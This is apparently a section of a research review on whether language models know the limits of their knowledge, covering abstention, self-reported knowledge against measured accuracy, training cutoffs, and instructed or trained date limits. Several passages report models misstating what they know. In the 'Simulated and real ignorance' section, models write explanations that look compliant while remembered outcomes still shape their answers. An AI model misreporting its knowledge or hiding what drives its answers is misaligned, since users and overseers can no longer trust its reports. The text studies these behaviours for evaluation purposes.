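The first three models took the original version of the test. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so Fable 5.2's improvement is probably larger than it looks. But most of the fall in wrong answers between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5.2 comes from greater knowledge. When the newer model fails to answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about as often as the older one did. That rate has fallen much further in Google's models, from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for the newest ones.

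A low hallucination rate has the same weakness as a high abstention rate, because a model can achieve it by rarely answering. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate in the current results, at 8%. In September, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, at 1%. Such models probably know few of the answers and decline most questions.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, describe a similar trade-off. Anthropic reports that on factual questions without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score. The newer model seems mainly to have a lower threshold for answering. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. This is further evidence that a model can be unsure without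 saying so in its reply. Claude Sonnet 5, which leads EHQ-3000, fabricates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic.

Unlike these figures, LLMLagBench measures how models handle events after their training cutoff, but its questions end in October 2025. A model trained on text from 2026 could have learned all the answers, so the test would need newer questions to measure how that model handles events it has never read about.

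## Comparing what models answer with what they claim to know

Declining to answer does not by itself show what a model knows, so some researchers ask models both to state a fact and to say whether they know it. These comparisons show that a model's claims about its knowledge give some information about what it knows, but models err in opposite directions. Some say they do not know facts that they can state correctly, while others continue to claim knowledge well past the point where they stop answering correctly.

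### Early self-evaluation tests

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) describes two ways to obtain a model's judgement of its own knowledge. In one, the model answers a question, then receives the question and its answer again and labels the answer "true" or "false". The probability it gives to "true" is its estimate that the answer is right. The results were encouraging, especially for larger models, and improved when the prompt also included other answers the model had written to the same question.

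The other method asks the model for the probability that it knows the answer, without showing it a proposed one. The researchers trained models to produce this estimate. It was a good predictor of whether the model knew the answer on familiar kinds of questions, and it rose when the prompt contained a relevant document. On new kinds of tasks, it was still partly informative but poorly calibrated. This could matter at the training cutoff, because questions about events the model has never read about may also be a new kind of question for it.

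### A claim for every fact

Qian and colleagues made a much more detailed comparison with FinDendro, their set of American financial questions. They built it to check backtesting, the practice of running a forecasting method on past markets to see how well it would have done. A language model's training data may include what happened next, so some users ask the model what it already knows and keep only the events it says it does not know.

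The set contains 2,226 facts from 1999 to 2026. They are 1,353 monthly values of economic series such as inflation and the oil price, 540 month-end share prices and 333 Federal Reserve rate decisions. Slightly more than half date from 2021 or later, because the models' cutoffs fall in those years. For the economic series, the right answer is the first published figure, not a later revision.

Each fact leads to four separate prompts, shown here for inflation in June 2023.

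| Prompt | Request | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Give the inflation rate for June 2023 | 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% or 2.8% |
| Recall | Recall the rate from memory | Each rate twice, once as known and once as a guess |
| Predict | Predict the rate | Each rate twice, once as already known and once as a prediction |
| Dated prediction | Predict the rate as if today were May 31, 2023 | The same as for "Predict" |

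A model that says it does not know the answer must still choose one of four options. In one case, GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then chose $55.51, which was correct. One correct guess proves little, but a high rate of correct guesses would show that the model's denials are often wrong.

To measure knowledge, the researchers use only the 1,007 numerical facts on which repeating last month's value fails, together with all 333 rate decisions. The numerical questions have four options and the rate decisions three, so the accuracy expected from guessing on these 1,340 controlled facts is

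(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

### How much the models under-claim

GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% when asked to recall them. Qian and colleagues conclude from results like these that frontier models underreport what they know.

Those two percentages exaggerate the difference, partly because the 38% covers all 2,226 facts and the 76% covers only the 1,340 controlled ones. The published figures imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts. The 76% also includes lucky guesses. Correcting for them in the same way as for Ling and colleagues' logic problems puts the share GPT-5 knew at (0.76 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about 67%. On this estimate, GPT-5 still claimed to know too little, but by about 22 percentage points instead of 38. The next table applies the same correction to all four larger models, and its last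 two columns are estimates from the published results.

| Model | Right answers | Facts known, after allowing for guesses | Facts claimed as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | about 67% | about 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | about 37% | about 36% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | about 32% | about 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | about 22% | about 52% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o claim to know about as many facts as they seem to know, while Llama claims to know more than twice as many as it seems to. The correction for guessing is rough because it treats every answer as either a memory or a blind guess. A model that worked out a likely value from a trend would appear to remember more than it does.

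Even if the number of facts a model claims to know matches the number it gets right, they may not be the same facts. DeepSeek was right on 65% of the facts it claimed to know and 48% of those it denied knowing, so its claims were a weak guide to which facts it would get right. The figures were 83% and 34% for GPT-4o, 95% and 61% for GPT-5, and 58% and 29% for Llama.

Part of each difference could come from dates alone, because a model may both know less and claim less about recent years. The researchers therefore compared facts a model claimed to know with facts from the same period that it denied knowing. The difference in accuracy was 39 percentage points for GPT-4o, 28 for Llama, 18 for GPT-5 and 8 for DeepSeek. None of these differences is likely to be due to chance, so the claims contain some information about individual facts.

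How often the models claimed to know an answer also varied with the subject. GPT-5 chose the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. GPT-4o was right on 33% of them and claimed to know none. On Federal Reserve decisions, the rate at which each of the four models claimed to know the answer was within 16 percentage points of its accuracy. The models may judge by the kind of question. Few people remember a closing price to the cent, whereas rate decisions are widely reported. A model that had learned what people usually remember would produce this pattern without checking its own memory.

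By contrast, two small Qwen models, with eight and nine billion parameters, claimed to know about 70% of the facts but answered only 36–37% of the controlled ones correctly.

### Where the claims stop

Qian and colleagues compare each model's measured cutoff with the quarter in which it starts claiming to know the answer less often. The measured cutoff depends on a threshold halfway between chance and the model's earlier accuracy.

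| Model | Measured cutoff | Claims end | Self-reported cutoff | Reported cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

The four dates nearly coincide for GPT-5 but not for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose self-reported cutoff was two years too early. Llama kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to about chance. It may have been repeating old values during that period, but the test cannot show whether it was.

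In this test, Llama's measured cutoff is ten quarters earlier than the one Meta reports. Pęzik and colleagues found gaps of only three to nine months for the Llama models they tested on news. Both results can be correct, because a model can learn the main events of 2022 without learning that year's monthly exchange rates. Llama may therefore have correctly stated that its training data covered 2022 but incorrectly claimed to know these figures.

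The result for Llama is fairly robust. Its gap was still six to seven quarters when the researchers set the accuracy threshold a third of the way from chance to the earlier level, instead of halfway. The dates for GPT-5 and DeepSeek moved by at most one quarter. But GPT-4o's gap grew from one quarter to six, so its near match in the table depends on the choice of threshold.

### What a disclaimer is worth

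GPT-5 disclaimed all 231 controlled facts from after its measured cutoff, meaning that it said it did not know them. A test that used only post-cutoff questions would give it a perfect score. But it also disclaimed 46% of the 1,109 earlier facts, or about 510. The share of its disclaimers that concern facts past the cutoff is therefore

231 / (231 + 510) ≈ 31%

Llama disclaimed 78% of the 629 facts after its own measured cutoff, about 491, and 22% of the 711 before it, about 156. The share of its disclaimers past the cutoff is

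491 / (491 + 156) ≈ 76%

When the task is to flag facts from after the cutoff, GPT-5 misses none, but most of the facts it flags are from before the cutoff. Llama misses 22% of the later facts but raises fewer false alarms.

These shares also depend on how many of the test's facts date from before and after each model's measured cutoff. GPT-5 was tested on almost five earlier facts for every later one, while Llama was tested on nearly equal numbers because its cutoff was much earlier. The last column below shows what the share would be if every model were tested on equal numbers.

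| Model | Later facts disclaimed | Earlier facts disclaimed | Share of disclaimers past the cutoff | Same share with equal numbers of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 46% | 31% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 57% | 26% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 60% | 42% | 62% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78% | 22% | 76% | 78% |

With equal numbers, the difference between GPT-5 and Llama shrinks from 45 points to 10. How far someone can trust a model's disclaimers therefore also depends on how many of their questions concern events after its cutoff.

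When a model disclaims knowledge of an earlier fact, the disclaimer is a false alarm about the date, but the model may still not know the fact. Llama chose the right option for 31% of the earlier facts it disclaimed, close to the 27% expected from guessing, so it probably did not know most of them. GPT-5 chose correctly for 75%, which implies that it knew about two-thirds of them after allowing for guesses. Llama is therefore usually right when it says it does not know, but its claims to know are unreliable, since only 58% of them go with a right answer. GPT-5's claims to know are reliable, but many of its disclaimers are false.

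GPT-5's errors are the more serious problem for backtesting. A user who kept only the facts that GPT-5 claimed not to know would still have several hundred whose outcomes the model could probably recall.

### When the prompt changes the claim

Rewording a prompt can change how many of the same facts a model claims to know. When the prompt said "predict" instead of "recall", the share of facts claimed rose from 48% to 63% for Llama and from 20% to 33% for GPT-4o, but only from 38% to 39% for GPT-5.

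The effect was much larger when the researchers told each model to assume that it was the last day of the month before the one in question and to answer as it would have then. GPT-5's claims to know fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. DeepSeek's claims rose from 37% to 46%, again with almost the same accuracy.

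GPT-5 was not necessarily wrong to change its claim. On May 31, 2023, nobody knew the inflation rate for June, so a model acting out that date should say it does not know. But GPT-5 should also have chosen its answers without using later information, and it evidently used some. For facts from before its measured cutoff, 82% of the answers GPT-5 labelled as predictions were right, while its accuracy on later facts was 39%. Other tests of past-date instructions examine whether firmer wording would help.

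Telling a model its training cutoff can also change what it claims to know. Without a stated cutoff, GPT-4o denied knowledge of anything from November 2023 onward, but it gave the date of the meeting between presidents Biden and Xi when Paleka and colleagues moved its stated cutoff forward a month. This suggests that its denial was based on a learned date rather than a search of its memory.

This is only one example, however, and the date may have been a guess. A stronger test would use many unpredictable events and include some invented ones. If the hint led the model to describe only the real events, it would have revealed hidden knowledge, but if the model described the invented ones too, the hint would have made it more willing to fabricate.

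### How far the financial results reach

FinDendro covers one country and three kinds of financial fact, and exact monthly values may be unusually hard for a model to recognise as known. Each model answered each prompt only once, choosing from fixed options. These did not let it express partial knowledge, such as remembering that inflation was about 3%, as it could in open conversation. Qian and colleagues also acknowledge that their controls rule out only the simplest way a model could get a right answer without remembering it.

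The four larger models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the figures do not describe the current frontier. The direction of the errors may also be different in newer models, since it already differs between GPT-5 and Llama.

Models trained only on text from before a known date could provide a check on the method, because their cutoffs are certain. Qian and colleagues tried three families of such models, including Yan and colleagues' DatedGPT, and the models' accuracy was close to chance both before and after their cutoffs. Yan and colleagues could detect their models' cutoffs from perplexity, so a model can predict text from before its cutoff better than later text without having memorised the figures in the earlier text. The models Qian and colleagues tried were small, and a larger one with a strict cutoff would be more informative.

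### Choosing events by asking the model

False denials of knowledge can also affect research that uses them to select its material. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested whether lessons about persuasion techniques help people and models judge unfamiliar claims. They needed events that GPT-4o-mini, which has a cutoff of October 2023, knew nothing about.

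They asked the model about 20 topics from after that date: when each event occurred, whether the model had reliable knowledge of it and which facts it could recall. They kept the eight topics on which the model reported no reliable knowledge, gave no facts and had the lowest confidence. They then showed it 800 false claims about those topics, written by another model, and asked what it based each verdict on. It reported no basis for 398 claims and general knowledge for 370. For the other 32, it almost always reported recognising a familiar conspiracy theory.

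Guo and colleagues note that both steps rely on the model's own reports, and some of those reports look doubtful. The model answered that it did not know of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the American government, although the Heritage Foundation launched it in 2022. "Murder, Homicide, and Violent-Crime Cases" also counted as unknown, though such cases existed before October 2023. The model may have interpreted the description as referring to particular recent crimes.

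The experiment provides a partial check on the model's reports about individual claims. The model rated how believable each claim was on a scale from 1 to 7. Without any lesson in persuasion, it rated true claims 1.27 points higher than false claims it said it could judge from general knowledge, but only 0.28 points higher than false claims it said it had no basis for judging. Its reports therefore tracked some property of the claims, possibly how absurd they were. A model can reject the idea that the World Economic Forum implants microchips without knowing anything about the forum's 2024 meeting.

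### Limits beyond dates

Other tests compare models' claims with their performance on difficult questions and tasks. These tests can show whether the errors at the cutoff are part of a wider problem, though a model may fail a task even when it knows the relevant facts.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 453 expert-level questions and asked them in a separate conversation whether they knew how to solve each one. The score is the percentage of questions for which the model said "yes" and had answered correctly, or said "no" and had answered wrongly.

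On hard questions, a model can get a high score on this measure by always saying "no". A model that does this and answers 30% correctly would score 70, even though its replies do not separate the questions it can answer from the others. Choosing "yes" or "no" at random would score 50 on average, whatever the model's accuracy. Li and colleagues give a random baseline of 20.2, so beating it is no evidence that a model can recognise its limits.

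The researchers also compared models with 36 people and found that people scored much higher in "self-awareness", a category that includes this task. The lowest-scoring group of people beat the median model by 50.6%. But the category also includes recognising one's own writing, and the researchers gave every person full marks for that after three pilot participants made no mistakes. The people also answered only 15 of the questions about the limits of their knowledge. The 50.6% therefore does not measure how much better people are at judging what they know.

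Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*, asked five models to define their own limits by writing tasks they could barely manage and tasks they could not do, with a reason for each impossible task. They then gave each model 400 of its own tasks of each kind and let it either attempt each task or reject it for a stated reason. They counted agreement when a model attempted a task it had called possible, or rejected one it had called impossible for the original reason.

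GPT-4o and Mistral Large reached the best agreement, 80%, each with a different form of prompt. According to the abstract, models are unsure of their capabilities "more than 80% of the time", but the paper's results show disagreement in at least 20% of cases. A model that attempted everything would score 50%, which makes even 80% less impressive.

One permitted reason for a task to be impossible was that it needed information from after the model's training cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, proposed analyzing the effects of the 2024 Paris Olympics, a sensible choice because the Games took place that summer, after its reported cutoff of April 2024. Kale and Nadadur group such tasks with ones whose time frame is vague. When given the tasks it had written for this group, Mistral Large rejected 88% for the original reason, while Gemini 1.5 Flash rejected only 24% of its own.

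These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, so a model could agree with itself every time and still be wrong about what it can do. If a model tries to analyze an event it has never read about, the test counts the attempt as treating the task as possible, whether or not the model made up the contents.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) compared models' predictions with their actual results on 1,140 short programming tasks. Each model estimated its probability of success before attempting a task. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave higher probabilities, on average, to tasks they could solve than to tasks they could not. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, although successive Claude models did improve.

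In another experiment the researchers offered each model a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. If the chance of success is p, the expected profit from accepting is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A model should therefore accept a contract only when p is above one half, which is the same cutoff as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that predicted its successes perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract.

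The models' decisions were roughly sensible given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. After several failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 declined more contracts and earned considerably more. The gain came mainly from greater caution, a change in what Nelson and Narens call control. Their monitoring, or ability to tell which tasks they could solve, had hardly improved.

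In the last experiment, models worked on longer programming tasks and predicted after each step whether they would succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others. Barkan and colleagues had to turn reasoning off for the short tasks, because a model could otherwise have solved a task before predicting whether it would succeed.

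## Imposing a limit by instruction or by training

In the tests described so far, training had already fixed each model's cutoff, so researchers could only compare its behaviour on either side. They can instead pick a date, tell or train the model to treat it as the end of its knowledge, and check whether its answers change there. Asking the same model the same questions without the limit shows what it knows.

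An instruction doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can change only what Nelson and Narens call control, whereas training can change what a model knows, how readily it answers, or both.

### Telling a model to forget

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), Gao, Zhang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o that their memory ended on the last day of a chosen year, and that they must assume they had never learned anything after that date, even if it seemed obvious. They then asked the models about the knowledge to be set aside, using three sets of questions that differed in how direct they were.

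| What the model must set aside | Example question | Stated limit | Usual answer | Answer that fits the limit | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct fact (675 questions) | Who is the American president? | 2022 | Donald Trump | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| A newer word meaning (303) | What does "TikTok" mean? | About 2010 | A video platform | The sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| A cause of the answer (689) | In which year are the Tokyo Olympics? | 2018 | 2021 | 2020 | 19.2% |

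To answer "2020" to the Olympics question, a model has to disregard the pandemic that delayed the Games, which the question doesn't mention. The models rarely did so.

The high success rates are weaker evidence than they look. For direct facts and causes, the model chooses between two answers, and a success means only that the instruction changed its choice. In every question, the correct answer changes after the limit, so a model that reversed its usual answer whenever it saw a date would score 100%. Including questions whose answers stayed the same would have revealed this behavior.

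For word meanings, the researchers use a numerical measure of similarity to compare the model's definition with the old and new ones:

old share = similarity to old meaning / (similarity to old meaning + similarity to new meaning)

The instruction succeeds if it raises this share by any amount, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.41 would count even though the definition would still be closer to the new meaning. If the instruction only changed the wording at random, the share would rise about half the time, so 70% is not far above chance.

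Models trained to reason did much better when they had to disregard a cause. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in about 71% of cases and OpenAI's o3 in about 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o. A reasoning model can work out what people expected in 2018, for instance from the four-year cycle of the Olympics, but doing so doesn't remove its access to what happened later.

### Simulated and real ignorance

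A more demanding test is whether a model told to ignore an outcome performs like one that never learned it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. The models had to simulate ignorance on 201 of the questions, whose outcomes came before the earliest of the models' reported cutoffs. They were actually ignorant of the outcomes of the other 276, which came after the latest reported cutoff.

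The models gave probabilities, which the researchers scored with the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the instruction worked and the two sets of questions were equally hard, the models should score about the same on both.

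They scored better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, ranging from 33% on politics and geopolitics questions to 91% on business questions. Li and colleagues suggest that widely covered events such as elections are harder for a model to disregard.

The later questions might have been harder. To check, the researchers looked at early forecasts by Metaculus users, who scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. That gap is much smaller than the models', but the check is incomplete because the users could read current news, whereas a model that followed the instruction would have to predict events of 2025 from what people knew at the end of 2022. Such a model should do worse on the later questions because it has to forecast further ahead.

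A comparison of two models deals with this problem better. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 fall before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions neither model could have learned about. Each model's score also worsened sharply around its own cutoff. This is good evidence that remembered outcomes improved the forecasts, though it comes from only two models.

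A remembered outcome can shift the probability a model gives without appearing in its written reasoning. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning under the limit, an automated check found no reference to later information in 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations and 98.2% of the other models'. The gap was still 0.097 for the reasoning models and 0.067 for the others.

Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, teaches reasoning models to write compliant explanations that still lead to the remembered answer. Their experiment does not test this, and the reasoning models may also have remembered more outcomes. The result does not contradict the better performance of reasoning models in Gao and colleagues' test, which counted any change of answer as a success. A model can learn to give the answer that people expected in 2018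 even if its knowledge of later events still affects its forecasts.

One of the paper's examples shows how poorly a stated limit can work. The paper says Gemini 2.5 Pro really didn't know the answer to a question about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by January 1, 2025, but the ceasefire began in November 2024, before the model's listed cutoff of January 2025. In its reasoning, the model also cited a report from November 25, 2024, almost two years past the limit it was supposed to observe.

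Economic data give similar results. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found in *The Memorization Problem* (2025) that GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed when they told it to ignore everything after 2010. In Qian and colleagues' financial test, a declared date almost eliminated GPT-5's claims to know but barely changed its accuracy.

### Choosing a better instruction

Some instructions work better than others. ExAnte (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tasks that test whether models can answer using only what people knew by a given date. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts two of these tasks. One asks the model for the date of an unexpected event and sets the limit 1, 14 or 30 days before it. For example, one question asks when rescuers brought twelve boys and their football coach out of a flooded cave in Thailand, which happened on July 10,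 2018. With a limit of June 10, the model should reply that it doesn't know, and the researchers count the correct date as a leak.

| Model | Leaks, limit 1 day before | Leaks, 14 days before | Leaks, 30 days before | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% | 42.0% |

Ding and colleagues attribute the higher rates at one day to a weak grasp of fine time boundaries. Guessing could also contribute. If a model has to name a date and picks the day after the stated limit, it will always be right in the one-day version without remembering anything. Such guessing can't explain Gemini's results, which hardly change with the gap.

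The wording and position of the limit also mattered. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" produced fewer leaks than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and both worked better before the question than after it. The researchers conclude that the models respond to surface features of the prompt and do not check each fact against a date. Position is stronger evidence for this than wording, because the two instructions differ slightly in meaning. The first forbids the use of later facts, while the second only implies that the model should not use them.

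In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their limit in one sentence and then give a short overview of relevant facts, with their years, before answering. The next table shows how often models chose the answer that fitted the limit on Gao and colleagues' questions about causes, this time with four options.

| Model | Limit only | Limit and step-by-step reasoning | Limit, restatement and overview |
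|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

The recall prompts helped all three models. Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success, perhaps because it led the model to bring up later events.

These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. With the same instruction, GPT-4o changed its usual answer on 57% of the questions here but on only 14% in the original study. In that study, Asai and colleagues had removed questions that any of their models got wrong without a limit, and they offered more options.

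Some of the expected answers are also wrong. One question asks for the host of the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations with a limit of 2010, and the expected answer is Morocco, which lost the right to host in 2014. African football's governing body chose Morocco only in January 2011, so a model that kept to the limit could not know about that choice, and the question has no option for saying that the host is unknown.

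Asai and colleagues also built a test from 900 historical events, 100 from each century since the thirteenth. They kept only events that the model could date correctly, then set a limit between zero and nine years before each event and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. The expected answer was always "No", which Llama 3.3 70B gave 72.0% of the time with the basic instruction and 89.5% with both recall prompts. Because the test included no events from before the limit, it can't distinguish a model that applies the date from one that has become more likely to answer "No" regardless of the date.

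An example from the paper shows that a model can pass such a test even when its reply includes information from after the limit. The question was whether El Salvador uses Bitcoin as legal tender, with a limit at the end of 2020. One reply first reported the vote of June 9, 2021, that made Bitcoin legal tender. It then stated that the model had no information from after 2020 and answered "No", which fits the limit. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

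### Ignoring a fact and lacking it

A model that fails to suppress information it has learned may still detect when information is missing. Jurors often find it hard to disregard a confession ruled inadmissible, but they easily recognise that they never heard from a witness who didn't appear. A model likewise has no memory to suppress when an event falls after its real cutoff, so the leaks in these experiments are not evidence that models cannot detect missing facts.

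Keeping to an imposed limit would not show that a model can detect the limits of its own knowledge. To keep to a limit of 2018, a model has to know about the COVID-19 pandemic and know that it began later. It has no such knowledge of events after its real cutoff. A model could therefore become excellent at observing stated limits without getting any better at recognising gaps in its knowledge.

The experiments show that a model's statements about the limit of its knowledge can change while the knowledge itself stays the same. Van Adrichem and colleagues' results support this. When they tried to change the year a model treats as current, the year it stated often changed but the year implied by its verbs did not. Tests of the knowledge itself should therefore use a measure that doesn't depend on whether the model reveals what it knows, such as the accuracy of its forecasts.

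### Training a model to observe a stated limit

Ding and colleagues tried to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to check replies against a date. Each training example contained a question, a limit, a possible reply and a critique written by GPT-5.4. For the cave rescue, the reply was the correct date. The critique explained that the rescue had not yet happened, so the reply should have been "I don't know". The models learned to write the critique and its verdict of right or wrong. In the test, they answered the questions without writing critiques.

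For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the models on suitable answers instead of critiques. In a second task, the models wrote short facts about a topic, such as a person or event, as of a given date. In the table, "accurate facts" is the share of those facts supported by information from before the limit.

| Model and training | Leaks on event dates | Leaks in written facts | Accurate facts |
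|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no extra training | 76.75% | 21.82% | 61.67% |
| 7B, trained on answers | 35.50% | 20.79% | 62.18% |
| 7B, trained on critiques | 0.75% | 14.04% | 66.24% |
| 14B, no extra training | 69.80% | 23.34% | 69.49% |
| 14B, trained on answers | 20.75% | 16.32% | 71.01% |
| 14B, trained on critiques | 5.80% | 11.76% | 73.81% |

Leakage fell from 76.75% to 0.75%, but a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have leaked nothing. Every limit was set before the event, so abstaining was always correct. Ding and colleagues did not measure needless refusal on this task, reasoning that there was no suitable earlier answer to reward. They could have set some limits after the event and checked whether the model still gave the date.

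The writing task is a partial check, because a model that refused everything would produce no accurate facts. Accuracy rose by about four to five percentage points, though some of that gain may come from the model choosing safer facts. When asked about the actress Emma Watson as of January 2011, the untrained model mentioned her appointment as a United Nations goodwill ambassador, which came in 2014. The trained model avoided this error, but its five facts included that she was 20 years old and that she "was a British actress".

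The dates in the critiques seem to have mattered. When the researchers instead used critiques that checked only whether a statement was true, the smaller model leaked in 22.01% of its written facts, about as often as before training. The original training still worked when the limit was phrased or placed differently, with leaks on event dates staying below 5%. The researchers did not test it on new subjects, and they name finance, law and scientific trends as areas for later work.

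This method also teaches a model to reply "I don't know" about facts it may know well. That is reasonable when a user asks it to answer as of an earlier date, but the reply would be false as a report of what the model knows. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that similar training could be misused to hide a model's reliance on later knowledge. They did not test whether later knowledge still affected forecasts, as it did for the models Li and colleagues instructed.

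### Matching "I don't know" to missing facts

In ordinary use, a model should say "I don't know" when it lacks the fact it is asked for. Zhang, Diao and colleagues proposed an early way to train this in *R-Tuning* (2023). They had a model answer the training questions, labelled those it got right as "sure" and those it got wrong as "unsure", and fine-tuned the model to express that judgement. The labels depend on the model, so a question that one model should decline may be one that another should answer.

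The researchers reported that the training made models better at answering questions when they knew the answer and declining when they didn't, including on tasks outside the training set. This generalization matters for questions about events after the training cutoff, because developers can't write training examples about those events in advance.

However, sorting questions by one answer is crude, because a lucky guess gets the label "sure" and a momentary error on a familiar fact gets "unsure". Aijaz and colleagues' rule uses eight attempts per question, which can reveal facts that the model gets right only some of the time. If a model is right three times out of eight, a single attempt has a five-in-eight chance of labelling the fact "unsure". Training on such labels may teach the model to decline some questions it could often answer, or to be sure about answers it usually gets wrong.

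### Teaching an invented future

Experimenters can control what a model knows by inventing the facts. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, created 41 sets of events dated 2030 to 2035, including elections, natural disasters and a football World Cup. Two people checked the events for contradictions. No real training text could contain these events, and they rarely conflict with what a model has already learned, unlike most invented facts, such as a claim that the United Kingdom is part of Oceania.

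The researchers wanted to find a way to update models, but their method also creates an artificial cutoff. GPT-4.1 wrote news articles about the events, and three small models learned to predict the text. The models then trained on pairs of replies, one better and one worse, with this loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(a/a₀) − ln(b/b₀)])

Here a and b are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the better and worse replies, and a₀ and b₀ are the probabilities it gave before this stage. The function σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β was 0.1. At first the ratios a/a₀ and b/b₀ are both 1, and the loss is 0.69. If the better reply becomes ten times as probable and the worse one a tenth as probable, the loss falls to 0.49. Training lowers the loss, so it makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one.

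For questions about the events in the articles, the better reply gave the right answer, and the worse one gave an outdated or invented answer or abstained unnecessarily. In another 40% of the event pairs, covering three situations, the better reply was an abstention.

| Question about | Example or date | Reason given for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| A missing detail of a known event | The temperature on the day of a disaster | The model's information is not detailed enough |
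| Another invented event | 2030–2035 | The model has no record of it |
| Another invented event | 2036 or later | It falls after the model's cutoff of December 2035 |

The distinction between the last two rows is useful for studying self-knowledge. A model can decline a question about 2036 just by comparing dates, but this doesn't help with an unfamiliar storm in 2032, because the model has learned about other events from that year.

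The researchers taught each model 542 invented facts, then measured how often it abstained on 258 questions it had no basis for answering. The next table shows the results. The full method combines the event training with general examples of good replies.

| Model | Abstained before training | Abstained after event training only | Abstained after the full method | Right answers about taught events after the full method |
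|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% | 73.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% | 64.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% | 79.1% |

Llama's abstention rate rose by only two points, but training had made its task harder. Before training, Llama had no information about the 2030s and could decline every question that mentioned them. Afterwards, it had to answer some of those questions and decline others. Its results therefore suggest some ability to distinguish the questions it should answer from those it should decline, although OLMo became worse at abstaining.

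Training a model on new events can almost eliminate abstention if nothing counteracts the effect. In a smaller experiment with 150 facts, Llama abstained on 82.86% of unanswerable questions before training and on 1.43% after training only to predict text about the invented events. Training on some events of the 2030s led it to answer questions about others it had never encountered. This fits the theoretical argument that training a model to predict text does little to encourage abstention.

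The order of training also mattered. When the researchers alternated between event pairs and general examples at every step, the model correctly answered 89.5% of the questions about taught events but abstained on only 2.86% of the unanswerable ones. When they trained it on the event pairs first and the general examples second, it answered 85.55% correctly. The paper gives two abstention rates for that order, 82.86% and 70.00%, so the size of the recovery is uncertain. In another test, raising the share of abstention examples from 10% to 50% increased abstention by nearly 53% and reduced accuracy by 6.2%.

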